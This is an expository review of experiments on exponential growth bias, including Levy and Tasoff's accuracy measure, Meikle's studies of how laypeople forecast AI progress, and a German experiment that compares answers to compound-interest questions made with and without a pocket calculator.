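# Whether calculating growth rates corrects exponential growth bias in technology forecasts

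## Exponential growth, the bias, and the steps of a calculated forecast

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. Savings that earn 5% every year grow exponentially, and so does an epidemic that doubles every three days. People who guess the result of such growth usually guess too low, often by a wide margin. Economists and psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias, and it has appeared in experiments since 1975.

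The bias matters in technology forecasting because several measures of computing power have grown exponentially for decades. Many of the experimenters wanted to measure intuition, so they asked participants for a best guess and ruled out calculators. A forecaster, by contrast, can look up past growth, enter it in a spreadsheet and read off the figure for ten years ahead. Whether this procedure removes the bias depends on which part of the forecast went wrong and how much help the forecaster had, since "with a calculator" covers several different situations.

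### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant rate reaches this value after a given number of periods:

start × (1 + rate)^periods

The rate is entered as a fraction, so 8% is 0.08 and a doubling is 1. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, taught the formula to a group of American adults using the example of a savings account. An account of $30,000 that earns 8% a year for 32 years grows to 30,000 × 1.08^32, or about $352,000. The total is that large because the interest compounds, meaning each year's 8% is applied to the total so far. Someone who applied it to the original $30,000 every year would add $2,400 a year and get $106,800.

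People who write about technology tend to quote a yearly factor ("fourfold a year") instead of a percentage. The factor is 1 + rate, so fourfold growth is a rate of 300%, not 400%. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the factor. For fourfold growth that is 0.693 / 1.386, or half a year, which makes sense because quadrupling takes two doublings. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling about every 3.6 months. A popular shortcut for small rates is to divide 70 by the percentage. At 2% a year a quantity doubles in about 35 years, so exponential growth can be slow. The shortcut is inaccurate at the speeds common in computing, and for fourfold growth it gives less than three months instead of six.

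Doubling times can make exponential growth easy to calculate mentally. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described an imaginary outbreak of 974 cases to Swiss students. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate apart from rounding. Projecting thirty days ahead from the daily rate requires a calculator to work out 1.26^30. With the doubling time, thirty days is ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, so 974 cases become just under a million.

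In exponential growth, most of the increase also comes at the end. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation on how people judge progress in artificial intelligence, gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles daily. After 27 days it has reached less than 1% of the world's population, and a week later it has reached everyone.

### What counts as the bias, and how to measure it

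In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) define the bias as a tendency to linearize exponential functions "when assessing them intuitively". In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff define it as a tendency to partially neglect compounding, without mentioning intuition.

For studying what calculation corrects, it is better to define the bias broadly, as neglect of compounding by any method, because the answer then depends on experiment. Under this definition, a person can show the bias even in a spreadsheet, for example by typing 30,000 + 32 × 2,400, which leaves out compounding. If the bias is instead defined as a feature of intuitive judgement, calculation removes it by definition, and any remaining error needs another name.

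Levy and Tasoff also supply a measure. They describe each person by a number α (alpha), for accuracy. Suppose one unit grows at a constant rate i for T periods. The true result is (1 + i)^T. A person with accuracy α perceives it as

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

At α = 1 the second term vanishes and the person is right. At α = 0 the expression shrinks to 1 + iT, which is straight-line growth. In between, it is as if the person let a fraction α of the interest compound and put the rest under the mattress (the image is Levy and Tasoff's, and they do not suggest that anyone really reasons this way). For a quantity that doubles every period, so that i = 1, the formula gives these perceptions:

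| Periods | α = 0 | α = 0.65 | α = 1 (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 153 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | about 22,400 | 1,048,576 |

The middle column uses a realistic value, since *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) reports an average of 0.65 among students working without tools.

In the first row everyone is right, because nothing has compounded after a single period. The measure differs in this from the earliest mathematical model of the bias, in which people make errors from the first period on. Levy and Tasoff tested whether people get the first period right by asking a national sample of Americans what $100 becomes after one period at 4%. About three-quarters gave the correct answer, $104. The remaining quarter had trouble with percentages, which is a different problem from neglecting compounding.

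Further down the table, the gap widens quickly. The person with α = 0.65 perceives 15% of the true value after ten periods and 2% after twenty, because they see growth as exponential in the long run, but at 65% per period instead of 100%. An α of 0.65 therefore does not mean 65% of the right answer. Nor is the perceived value a weighted average of the linear and exponential answers, although Schonger and Sele (2021) present it as one in *Intuition and exponential growth*. For ten doublings, a weighted average would give 669, while the formula in Levy and Tasoff's own papers gives 153.

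How much a given α matters depends on the growth rate. In Levy and Tasoff's model, after twenty periods of 5% growth, a person with α = 0.9 underestimates the final value by about 5%, and a fully biased person by about 25%. If the quantity doubles every period instead, the person with α = 0.9 underestimates it by 64%. A bias that would barely affect a savings plan can therefore make a forecast for a fast-growing technology badly wrong.

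The unit of time people think in also affects how much growth they perceive. If something grows fourfold a year for ten years, a person with α = 0.65 who thinks in years perceives a factor of about 50,000. If the same person is told that it doubles every six months, the perceived factor is about 22,400, because there are twice as many periods in which to neglect compounding. Lenders have used this effect. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at "1 percent per day". At that rate, a £1 debt compounds to £37.78 in a year, but a fully biased borrower would expect £4.65. Correct arithmetic gives the same result whether growth is stated per year or per six months, since 4^10 equals 2^20.

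### The four steps of a forecast

Suppose a type of machine could handle 5 units of work three years ago and can handle 320 today, and someone wants to know how many it will handle in five years.

The forecaster first has to find the growth rate. Here capacity has risen 64-fold in three years, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so it has quadrupled each year. Real data are messier, so a forecaster usually takes logarithms of the past values, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and fits a line to the points. The forecaster still has to choose which years and machines to include. The next step is to compound the growth over five years, which gives 320 × 4^5 = 327,680. The forecaster must then judge whether quadrupling will last that long, since real growth tends to run into limits. Finally, the forecaster has to accept the result and act on it, which may be unwelcome if the number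 is absurdly large or bad news for them.

An error in any one of these steps can spoil a forecast. If a forecaster misreads past growth and uses a yearly factor of three instead of four, a spreadsheet that compounds correctly will still enlarge the error each year. After five years, the forecast will be less than a quarter of what it should be (3^5 is 243, 4^5 is 1,024).

Low forecasts are weak evidence of exponential growth bias, because people may also forecast low when they expect growth to slow. The literature review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes "trend dampening", the tendency of people who extend a series of past figures by judgement to flatten even straight-line trends. Following work from 1985, the review attributes this to a reasonable expectation that most trends do not go on indefinitely. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every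 period, and two people both predict that it will grow roughly 150-fold over the next ten periods. One underestimates compounding (α = 0.65) and believes that the doubling will continue. The other compounds perfectly but expects seven more doublings and then growth of 6% a period, which gives 152-fold growth. Nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which person is biased, yet a calculator would raise the first person's forecast to 1,024-fold and leave the second's unchanged.

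The interest-rate questions in most experiments avoid this ambiguity by testing nearly nothing except compounding. Foltice's savings question is typical. Participants read that they have $30,000 in an account, that it earns a stated "constant annual interest rate" for a stated number of years, and that they make no deposits or withdrawals. They are told the rate and that it will not change, and they have little reason to resist the answer because the bank balance is imaginary. This is good experimental design, since a wrong answer has few possible causes. But a person could answer every such question correctly and still be poor at forecasting technology.

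Some studies test steps other than compounding a given rate. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, showed people several weeks of actual COVID-19 case counts and asked them to predict the number some weeks later. The question gave no growth rate, so participants had to estimate one from the data before projecting it. Meikle tested the last step, whether people accept the result. He let participants choose how human and computer intelligence compare today and how fast computers improve each year, showed them what their choices implied after fifty years, and asked how much they agreed. Because the compounding was done for them, their disagreement could not come from a compounding error. Participants who disagreed might have doubted that the growth would last so long, or they might have been engaging in motivated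 reasoning, which means judging a conclusion more harshly because one does not want it to be true.

To calculate compound growth, a person must know what to compute and then compute it correctly. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) sorts people's mistakes by these two steps, into conceptual and arithmetic errors. A calculator removes the arithmetic errors but not the conceptual ones, such as not knowing that one plus the growth rate must be raised to the power of the number of periods.

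### Five conditions that are easy to confuse

A claim that people underestimate exponential growth "even with a calculator", or only without one, means little unless we know what the experimenters allowed. There are five distinct conditions: the experimenters may forbid calculation, permit it, provide a tool, teach the method, or do the calculation themselves and show participants the result.

Experimenters vary in how strictly they forbid calculation. Meikle, in a study of growth in a bank account, told participants not to use a calculator or scratch paper. Cordes and colleagues banned calculators and phones in the first stage of their experiment but provided pen and paper, so participants could still multiply by hand. Schonger and Sele could only ask participants not to calculate, since they took part online from home. They explain that they wanted to measure intuitive perception, not skill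 with calculators, and they paid everyone the same fee so that nobody lost money by complying. Levy and Tasoff ran their experiment in a laboratory, where someone walked around to check that participants complied.

People who are allowed to use tools often do not use them. In their national study, Levy and Tasoff gave 569 Americans a week to answer questions online and paid them for accuracy. Participants were free to use a spreadsheet or ask a friend, but Levy and Tasoff deliberately did not mention tools, and only 6% reported using an online calculator. Such a study shows what people do when left to themselves, but little about how much a calculator helps someone who uses it. Levy and Tasoff acknowledge that the few who use one may already be better at the task.

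Researchers have tested the effect of calculation tools by giving them to participants. Cordes and colleagues gave each participant a pocket calculator for the second stage, which repeated the questions from the first. Foltice built a scientific calculator into an online survey, and Levy and Tasoff gave some of their laboratory students a spreadsheet. A calculator with a power key can work out 1.08^32 instantly, but participants in all three studies still had to know what to enter.

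Teaching addresses that gap. Foltice tested 354 adults without and then with a calculator, gave them all a five-to-ten-minute tutorial, and tested them again both ways. Half learned the formula and which keys to press. The other half learned to use a ready-made spreadsheet that did the compounding after they typed in a rate and a number of years. The spreadsheet lesson combines teaching with a better tool, since a person can follow it without learning why the numbers come out as they do.

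In the last condition, someone else does the calculation and shows the result. This removes both arithmetic and conceptual error from the compounding, but the errors that remain possible depend on what the experimenter then asks for. Levy and Tasoff gave two of their students the correct answers to some questions and paid them for accuracy, so the students only had to copy a number into a box. Meikle's participants had to say whether they believed the calculated result.

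## An experiment that forbade calculation

Meikle wanted to explain why advances in artificial intelligence (AI) surprise people. He argued that computing power has grown exponentially for about fifty years, that AI improves as computers do, and that people who underestimate exponential growth will therefore underestimate AI. When he wrote his dissertation in 2018, he knew of no earlier research on exponential growth bias in the context of technological progress. But when he measured the bias, in the third of his six studies, he asked participants about a bank account and did not allow them to calculate the answer.

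### One dollar at six growth rates

For Study 3, Meikle recruited 455 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 20 cents each. They were asked to imagine that a bank gave them $1 to deposit and then paid a fixed return every year. Each person saw one of six rates, from 10% to 500%, with 72 to 82 people per rate. The question gave the balances after one, two and three years (at 10%, $1.10, $1.21 and $1.33) and asked for the balances after twenty and forty years. Meikle asked for a "thoughtful best guess", without a calculator or scratch paper.

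Participants didn't need to know beforehand that interest compounds, because the worked example showed the yearly gain rising from 10 cents to 11 and then 12. They still had to judge intuitively how much the money would grow in twenty or forty years.

Meikle reports the share of participants who guessed too low and the median error, which is the middle value when everyone's distances from the correct answer are ranked. The table adds the correct answers.

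| Yearly growth | Correct, year 20 | Median error | Guessed too low | Correct, year 40 | Median error | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | $33.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | $66 | 79.5% | $7,523 | $7,473 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 97.6% | $11,057,332 | $11,057,197 | 100% |
| 100% | $1,048,576 | $1.03 million | 92.3% | $1.10 trillion | $1.10 trillion | 94.9% |

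At 250% and 500%, between 94.5% and 98.6% of participants guessed too low.

The evidence is weakest at 10% over twenty years, also the case most like ordinary saving. Only 47 of 77 people guessed too low. If people were equally likely to miss in either direction, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nineteen, though Meikle's discussion chapter still counts it as significant underestimation. The median error of $3.73 equals the error of someone who adds ten cents every year and answers $3.

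At 50% there is no such doubt, because everyone guessed too low for year 40. Subtracting the median error from the correct answer, about $11 million, therefore gives the median guess, which was $135. The same subtraction for year 20 gives a guess of about $40. Straight-line growth would give $11, so these participants did not ignore compounding entirely. But they seem to have thought that the second twenty years would multiply the money by a little over three, when the correct factor is 3,325, the same as for the first twenty.

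On Levy and Tasoff's scale, where α = 1 means perfect accuracy and α = 0 means assuming straight-line growth, $40 after twenty years corresponds to an α of about 0.4 and $135 after forty years to about 0.25. Both are well below the average of 0.65 among their students. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and questions, but it suggests that a single α does not describe a person's guesses over every time span.

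Meikle predicted that people would become less accurate as growth rates rose and horizons lengthened, and he concluded that they did. But he measured errors in dollars, which tend to grow with the right answer, so this result was almost inevitable. Someone who always guessed half the correct amount would be off by $3.36 after twenty years at 10% and by $550 billion after forty years of doubling, without being any worse at judging growth. Errors as a proportion of the right answer are a fairer test, and they mostly support his prediction. At 50%, the median guess was about 1% of the right answer after twenty years and about a thousandth of a percent after forty. However, raising the rate from 50% to 100% made no clear difference at year 20, perhaps because doubling is easier to do in one's head. The typical guess was still 1% or 2% of the right answer.

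### Why the averages look milder

In his discussion chapter, Meikle reports the averages of the same guesses, and the bias looks much smaller. For doubling over twenty years, he gives an average underestimation of 203%. The figure can exceed 100% because he divides the shortfall by the guess instead of by the correct answer. As he explains, if the correct answer were 100, the average estimate would be 33, so the shortfall would be 67, which is 203% of 33.

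The average guess was about $346,000, a third of the right answer. The median error, which Meikle rounds to $1.03 million, implies a typical guess of only $14,000 to $24,000. The average is higher because guesses cannot go below zero but have no upper limit, and a few very high ones pull it up.

The effect is stronger at forty years, where Meikle gives an average underestimation of 1,487%. This implies an average guess of about $69 billion. Four of the 78 participants did not guess too low, so they must each have guessed at least $1.1 trillion. Those four guesses would bring the average to $56 billion even if the other 74 participants had guessed zero.

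The averages also contain a contradiction. At 500% growth over forty years, four of 73 participants guessed the right answer or higher, so the average of all 73 guesses must be at least 5.5% of the right answer. Meikle reports an average underestimation of more than 4,248% for this case, which would put the average guess below 2.3% of the right answer. He may have excluded some answers before averaging. The medians are a better guide to what a typical participant thought, because a few extreme guesses barely change them.

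### People can run the numbers

Meikle names the ban on calculation as a weakness of Study 3. He explains that he wanted to measure intuition, not whether people could work out the answers. But he concedes that, for the question of whether people underestimate AI, people "will not be left to just their intuitions," because they can look up how quickly computing speed has grown and calculate where it will be if growth stays constant.

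He describes computing capability as doubling every two years, so twenty years of growth is ten doublings, which is easy to work out on paper. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year, and the closest rate that any participants saw was 50%.

The dissertation also contains a case in which forecasters relied on calculation. In 1990, biochemists set out to transcribe the human genome in fifteen years. They had transcribed one ten-thousandth of it the year before, and at that pace the work would have taken ten thousand years. As Meikle tells it, the scientists correctly predicted how fast computing speed would grow, and they finished in thirteen years. To meet a fifteen-year target from that start, output has to grow by about 75% a year, a rate few people would guess but anyone can quickly find with a spreadsheet.

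Calculating doesn't help much, though, if the result is then misreported. Meikle discussed his research in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, an April 2024 news article from the University of Kansas, where he teaches. He asked whether one would prefer a billion dollars or the money from doubling a penny 64 times. The billion intuitively seems like more, but according to the article, the penny comes to more than $184 billion. The actual figure is 2^64 cents, or about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. Since the digits 184 are right, somebody evidently did the calculation, and the mistake arose when somebody put the number into words.

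The slip does not affect Meikle's point, because the penny overtakes the billion at the 37th doubling. But it is hard to notice, since $184 billion already sounds astonishing. A reader can catch it by remembering that ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand. Sixty doublings therefore multiply the penny by a thousand six times, and the last four multiply the result by sixteen, which gives about 16 quintillion cents, or $160 quadrillion. Schonger and Sele retell an old legend that involves nearly the same number. The inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on, for a total of 2^64 − 1 grains.

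Study 3 doesn't show how much of the error a calculator would have removed, because Meikle had no comparison group that was allowed to use one. The study is good evidence that unaided guesses about fast growth are far too low, but its questions, like others about interest rates, test only the compounding step of a forecast. Participants may also have found the premise silly at the highest rates. A bank that paid 500% a year for forty years would owe its customer more than 13 nonillion dollars (13 followed by thirty zeros), and a person might write down a smaller number just because no such sum exists.

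### From a bank balance to slow AI forecasts

AI ability has no agreed unit, unlike a bank deposit, which grows by a stated percentage. Meikle argues that a self-driving car 34% as capable as a human driver has a long way to go if progress is linear, but is only one tripling from human level if progress is exponential. This assumes that driving ability can be measured on a scale where it grows exponentially, and Study 3 provides no evidence for that. Someone who projects computing power perfectly must still judge what machines will be able to do with it.

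Two of Meikle's other studies asked about AI directly. In Study 1, 213 people recruited in the same way gave the year in which they expected computers or robots to manage each of twelve tasks, or to have managed them already. Meikle collected the answers on September 19, 2017. By his reckoning, computers had already completed four of the tasks:

| Task | Year completed, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
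|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Meikle considered it a matter of judgement whether computers had succeeded at each of four more tasks: composing music, translating, programming and writing news articles at a human level. The median answers were 2025 for translation and 2030 for the others, and between 15% and 30% of participants answered "never".

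Most participants had clearly not kept up with AI news, and Meikle takes this as support for his view that exponential growth bias makes people underestimate AI. Someone who last paid attention to AI years earlier may have imagined slow, steady progress since then and so underestimated its current abilities. But Study 1 gave participants no growth rate and no earlier level to project from, so nobody can tell whether they made a compounding error or hadn't heard the news. The poker program Libratus, for example, had beaten four professionals only that year. The cancer task is also doubtful, because Meikle's evidence that computers were identifying cancer includes a report that IBM's Watson found the same treatments as doctors in 99% of a thousand cases, and choosing treatments is a different task. A participant who answered 2030 may also have been thinking of routine use in hospitals.

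A forecaster who makes the mistake seen in Study 1 will start from a value that is too low. Compounding keeps this error the same in proportion, because a start that is half as high gives a result that is half as high after any number of years. Looking up what AI can already do corrects the error, but calculation does not.

Study 2 should have given the strongest support for Meikle's argument, and it went against him. He put questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts to 388 laypeople and predicted that they would expect progress to be slower than the experts did. One question was when there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The other asked the same about the Turing test, which a computer passes if a person cannot tell its written answers from a human's,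 in this version over an hour of conversation. The median answers were:

| Question and group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence, laypeople | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Machine intelligence, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test, laypeople | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test, experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Laypeople never gave a later year than the experts, and their years for a 90% chance were 20 to 25 years earlier. Meikle ran no statistical tests because he did not have the experts' individual answers. The experts also answered between 2009 and 2013, while the laypeople answered in 2017. The Turing test figures come from 21 people at one conference. Meikle suggests that experts might be too cautious because they know how hard the technical problems are, or too hopeful because they are working on them.

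Study 2 undermines the simple explanation that the public lags behind experts because laypeople cannot compound. It does not prove that laypeople are free of the bias, since both groups could have expected progress to be too slow, the experts more so. It is also unknown how either group arrived at its dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, notes that progress in computer hardware has been regular enough for experts to use in their predictions. But a forecaster who uses it still has to judge how much hardware a machine would need to do most human jobs, which can't be calculated from a growth rate.

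Meikle also mentions a pilot study in which laypeople did give later dates than an expert. He asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, had told him that it probably would not happen until 2025 or 2030, and had described himself as more pessimistic than most experts. 2025 has passed and self-driving cars cover nowhere near 90% of miles, so it is too early to say that the laypeople were the ones who were wrong.

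More recent comparisons fit Meikle's account better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress in AI. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic.

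These gaps run in the direction Meikle predicted, but their cause is unclear. People who work at an AI company may be better at compounding than the public, but they also differ in what they have seen, what they believe about the next few years and what they would like to be true. Not every forecast that is too low comes from relying on intuition. In March 2025, Todd published figures for what the trend would imply by the end of 2026 if it continued, and they still turned out too low.

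Writers on AI policy nevertheless tend to assume that exponential growth bias is why people underestimate progress. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls repeated underestimates of AI progress an example of "exponential blindness". It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a task AI can reliably complete, which has been doubling every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve was S-shaped and about to level off, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. The researchers may well have been wrong, but they had studied the curve and concluded that the growth would not last, which is different from miscalculating how growth compounds.

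### No direct test so far

Meikle returned to the subject in a 2024 article with Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah. *Unaware and Unaccepting* examines exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning. According to the University of Kansas, several hundred Americans in two experiments considered how people and AI might interact decades from now. They rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which resembles the dissertation's Study 4 more than the bank question. The university's account does not include which growth rates the participants considered or whether they could use a calculator, so it is not evidence that the bias persists when people calculate.

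No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether calculating growth rates corrects exponential growth bias in technology forecasts. To test this, researchers would have to give people a technology's past figures, randomly assign them either to guess or to calculate its future level, and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. They would also have to ask participants whether they expected the growth to continue.

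Some forecasting exercises come fairly close. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* draws on a tournament whose participants predicted spending on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The analysis calculates the yearly growth those amounts imply. The forecasts can then be compared with a trend, but the comparison doesn't show why they differ from it.

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) dealt with growth rates more directly. It asked forecasters how likely it was that "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. METR meant this as a threefold acceleration, but found signs that some participants had understood it differently. Such an acceleration is easy to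 miscalculate. If a quantity quadruples every year, it grows 4,096-fold in six years, and it has to grow 64-fold a year to do the same in two. A forecaster who tripled the yearly factor instead would get twelvefold growth a year, or only 144-fold over two years.

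## The same questions with and without a pocket calculator

Cordes and colleagues made the comparison that Meikle's Study 3 lacked. Their 76 participants answered 14 questions about household finance with pen and paper, and then the same questions in a different order with a pocket calculator.

The participants were second-year business students at a German university. Their first-year courses had covered compound interest at length, and they scored an average of 3.93 out of 4 on a test of financial literacy. After the experiment, each student drew a numbered ball to select one of the 14 questions and was paid according to their answer to it. They received €15 for an exact answer, minus 15 cents for each percentage point of error, down to a minimum of zero.

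### Four levels of difficulty

The questions came in four levels. The table gives an example of each, with the correct answer.

| Level | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (six questions) | You invest €10,000 at 10% a year. What is it worth after 32 years? | €211,138 |
| 2 (two questions) | How much more is that than you would have had at 5%? | €163,488 |
| 3 (four questions) | You invest €10,000 at 10% for 36 years, but the fund takes 2% of the total at the end of each year. What is left? | €149,374 |
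| 4 (two questions) | You pay in €1,000 every year, starting today, at 9%. What do you have after 36 years? | €257,376 |

At level 1, students apply the compound interest formula once. At level 2, they apply it twice and then subtract. At level 3, two rates act on the same money, so students must multiply or divide one growth factor by another. Level 4 takes much more work because the first deposit grows for 36 years, the second for 35 and so on, and students must add all 36 results or know a formula for the sum. Cordes and colleagues expected most students to know the right formula at level 1 and few to know it at level 4.

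Half of the questions required working backwards from a later value to an earlier one. In one, participants had to calculate how much a person must invest today at 10% a year to have €100,000 in thirty years. The correct answer is €5,731. Someone who assumes linear growth would say €25,000, so people who underestimate growth give answers that are too high on these questions.

Forecasts about technology can have any of these structures. Projecting the speed of a machine from a constant growth rate is a level 1 problem. If the machines get faster and their number also grows, their total capacity is a level 3 problem. The total number of machines a company will sell over the next ten years is a sum like the one at level 4.

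### What disappeared with the calculator

Cordes and colleagues express each error as a percentage of the correct answer, whether the student's answer was too high or too low. They treat the error that remains with the calculator as conceptual and the reduction between the two rounds as arithmetic.

Suppose a student guesses that the €10,000 in the first example will grow to €55,000, which is 74% too low, and then gets the correct answer, €211,138, with the calculator. All 74 percentage points were arithmetic error. Another student guesses that the yearly deposits will grow to €15,000, which is 94% too low. With the calculator, this student gets €22,251, which is still 91% too low, so only three of the 94 points were arithmetic error.

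These two students are invented, but their errors are close to the medians:

| Level | Within 10% of the truth, no calculator | Within 10%, calculator | Median error, no calculator | Median error, calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 89% | 74% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 87% | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | 8% | 78% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2% | 10% | 94% | 91% |

At levels 1 to 3, the calculator moved the median answer from far off to exact or nearly exact. The errors in the first round were in the direction that exponential growth bias predicts. Across all levels, the median answer was 54% too low on the forward questions and 41% too high on the backward ones. So these students did have the bias, even though most of them knew the formula. They guessed without accounting for compounding when they could not do the calculation, but most of them stopped making this mistake once they could.

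The calculator hardly helped at level 4, where the median error with one was still 91.35%. Many students probably compounded a single deposit of €1,000 for 36 years and forgot the other 35 deposits, since that mistake produces the same error to two decimal places. Their answer would have been €22,251, which is impossible because the deposits alone add up to €36,000.

Perhaps the students did not check, but the wording of the question may also have misled them. The instruction to "assume no additional deposits or withdrawals" comes after the description of the yearly contributions, and a student in a hurry could take it to mean that only the first €1,000 goes in. In that case the students compounded correctly but misread the question. Cordes and colleagues would still count the error as conceptual, because they use the term for every error that a calculator doesn't fix, including those caused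 by questions that are too complicated.

The level 3 figures may slightly overstate how many students used the right method. In the table's example, a student who subtracts the 2% fee from the 10% growth rate and calculates with 8% will get €159,682. This method is wrong because the fee applies to the money after it has grown, but the answer is only 7% too high and so counts as correct. The same shortcut gives answers within 10% of the correct value on all four level 3 questions. It could account for some of the correct answers, but not most of them, since the median error was 0.1%.

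At the growth rates common in computing, the same kind of shortcut produces large errors. Suppose machines double in speed every year while their number grows by 50%. Total capacity then triples each year, which makes it 59,049 times as large after ten years. A forecaster who adds the two rates gets 150% growth a year instead of 200%, and concludes that capacity will be about 9,500 times as large. A calculator doesn't prevent this mistake, because the forecaster would be entering the wrong growth rate.

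### Confidence, and the price of a calculator

After each answer, the students stated how likely it was to be within 10% of the truth. In the first round they gave an average of 37%, and 8% of their answers were that close. With the calculator they judged their accuracy much better, except at level 4, where they put their chances at 59% and were within 10% of the truth 10% of the time.

The calculator raised students' confidence on the hardest questions by 23 percentage points but their accuracy by only 8. This is worrying for anyone who relies on calculated forecasts. Students who guess €15,000 know that they are guessing, but they may take €22,251 for the answer if they read it off a display.

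Cordes and colleagues also measured how much the students valued the calculator. After each question in the first round, students named the highest fee they would pay to have their later answer, made with the calculator, count instead of the one they had just given. At the end, the computer drew a random fee between €0 and €15. If it was below the student's limit, the student paid the drawn fee and earned money for the calculator answer. Otherwise, the first answer counted and the student paid nothing. It made sense for students to name what they really thought the calculator was worth, because their limit decided only whether they paid, not how much.

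| Level | Confidence, no calculator | Confidence, calculator | Average fee offered | What the calculator was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 89% | €8.27 | €8.23 |
| 2 | 32% | 83% | €8.62 | €8.00 |
| 3 | 34% | 80% | €8.78 | €7.49 |
| 4 | 36% | 59% | €8.65 | €1.62 |

The last column shows how much the calculator increased the student's earnings from the answer, on average. At level 1, the average offer was almost exactly what the calculator was worth. But the students offered about the same amount at every level, and at level 4 they would have paid more than five times its worth.

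Students offered an average of €8.52 for the calculator, but its average benefit was €7.04. Cordes and colleagues had expected overconfident students to see little need for a calculator and offer too little. For every extra euro that the calculator was worth on a question, the offer rose by only eight cents. Students' confidence in their first answer predicted their offers much better. A student with no confidence offered €5.57 more than one who was certain, other things being equal. The students apparently noticed when they were unsure and wanted help, but didn't consider whether a calculator would solve the problem.

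People outside the laboratory are probably less keen on calculators. Cordes and colleagues point out that Levy and Tasoff found much less interest in tools when they did not first ask people how confident they were in their own answers. Being asked this 14 times probably makes people less sure of their answers.

### How much of the gain came from the calculator

The calculator round always came second. Cordes and colleagues had no group that answered the questions twice without a calculator, so in principle some of the improvement could come from practice or from having time to think.

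Practice could explain a moderate improvement, but the median answer at levels 1 and 2 became exact, and people are unlikely to reach €211,138 by guessing again. *How to Decrease the Amortization Bias* (Foltice, 2015), an experiment with business students at the University of Münster, also provides some direct evidence on repetition. A control group of 64 students answered the same eight questions about loans twice in one session, with a calculator both times and no teaching about loans in between. Their median improvement was zero. The students did not know how to solve these questions, so practice might help more with easier ones, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 11% to 89%.

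Low effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. The students knew from the start that they would get a calculator later, and anyone who offered a high fee had little reason to try hard in the first round. Cordes and colleagues checked whether students who offered more spent less time on their answers, and found no clear relationship. So these students did not slacken more than the others, though all of them might have slackened a little. They did not rush, since the reported regressions imply an average of about 1.8 minutes per question without the calculator and 1.4 minutes with it.

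A flaw in the payment rule could produce low guesses even without bias. A guess of more than twice the right answer earns nothing, while a guess that is too low always earns something, so an unsure student benefits from aiming low. If this were the main cause of the errors, the answers to the backward questions would also have been too low, but they were too high.

A bigger difficulty is separating arithmetic errors from conceptual ones. With a calculator, a person who has forgotten the formula can still multiply by 1.1 thirty-two times. The improvement then counts as arithmetic, even though the calculator made up for a gap in knowledge. The reverse can happen at level 4. A student who understands the savings plan can add €1,000, multiply by 1.09 and repeat this 36 times, but few will do so in a minute and a half. If they give up and guess, their error counts as conceptual, even though they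 understood the plan and only lacked the patience to work it out.

The split between arithmetic and conceptual error also depends on who is answering. These students had learned the formula a year earlier, so at level 1 they mostly lacked a way to compute it. People who have never learned it would make mostly conceptual errors on the same question. The finding that nearly all of the error on simple questions is arithmetic therefore applies to trained people, who may be more like professional forecasters than like the public.

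### The savings formula applied to a loan

Two of the three experimenters, Foltice and Langer, had already studied what happens when people know one formula and need another. For *In Equations We Trust?* (2017), they asked students about savings and about loans, with and without a pocket calculator. They counted a student as knowing the compound interest formula if the student could answer savings questions correctly with the calculator. Foltice reports that more than 90% of the Münster students could do so consistently. For those students, the calculator removed the bias on savings questions.

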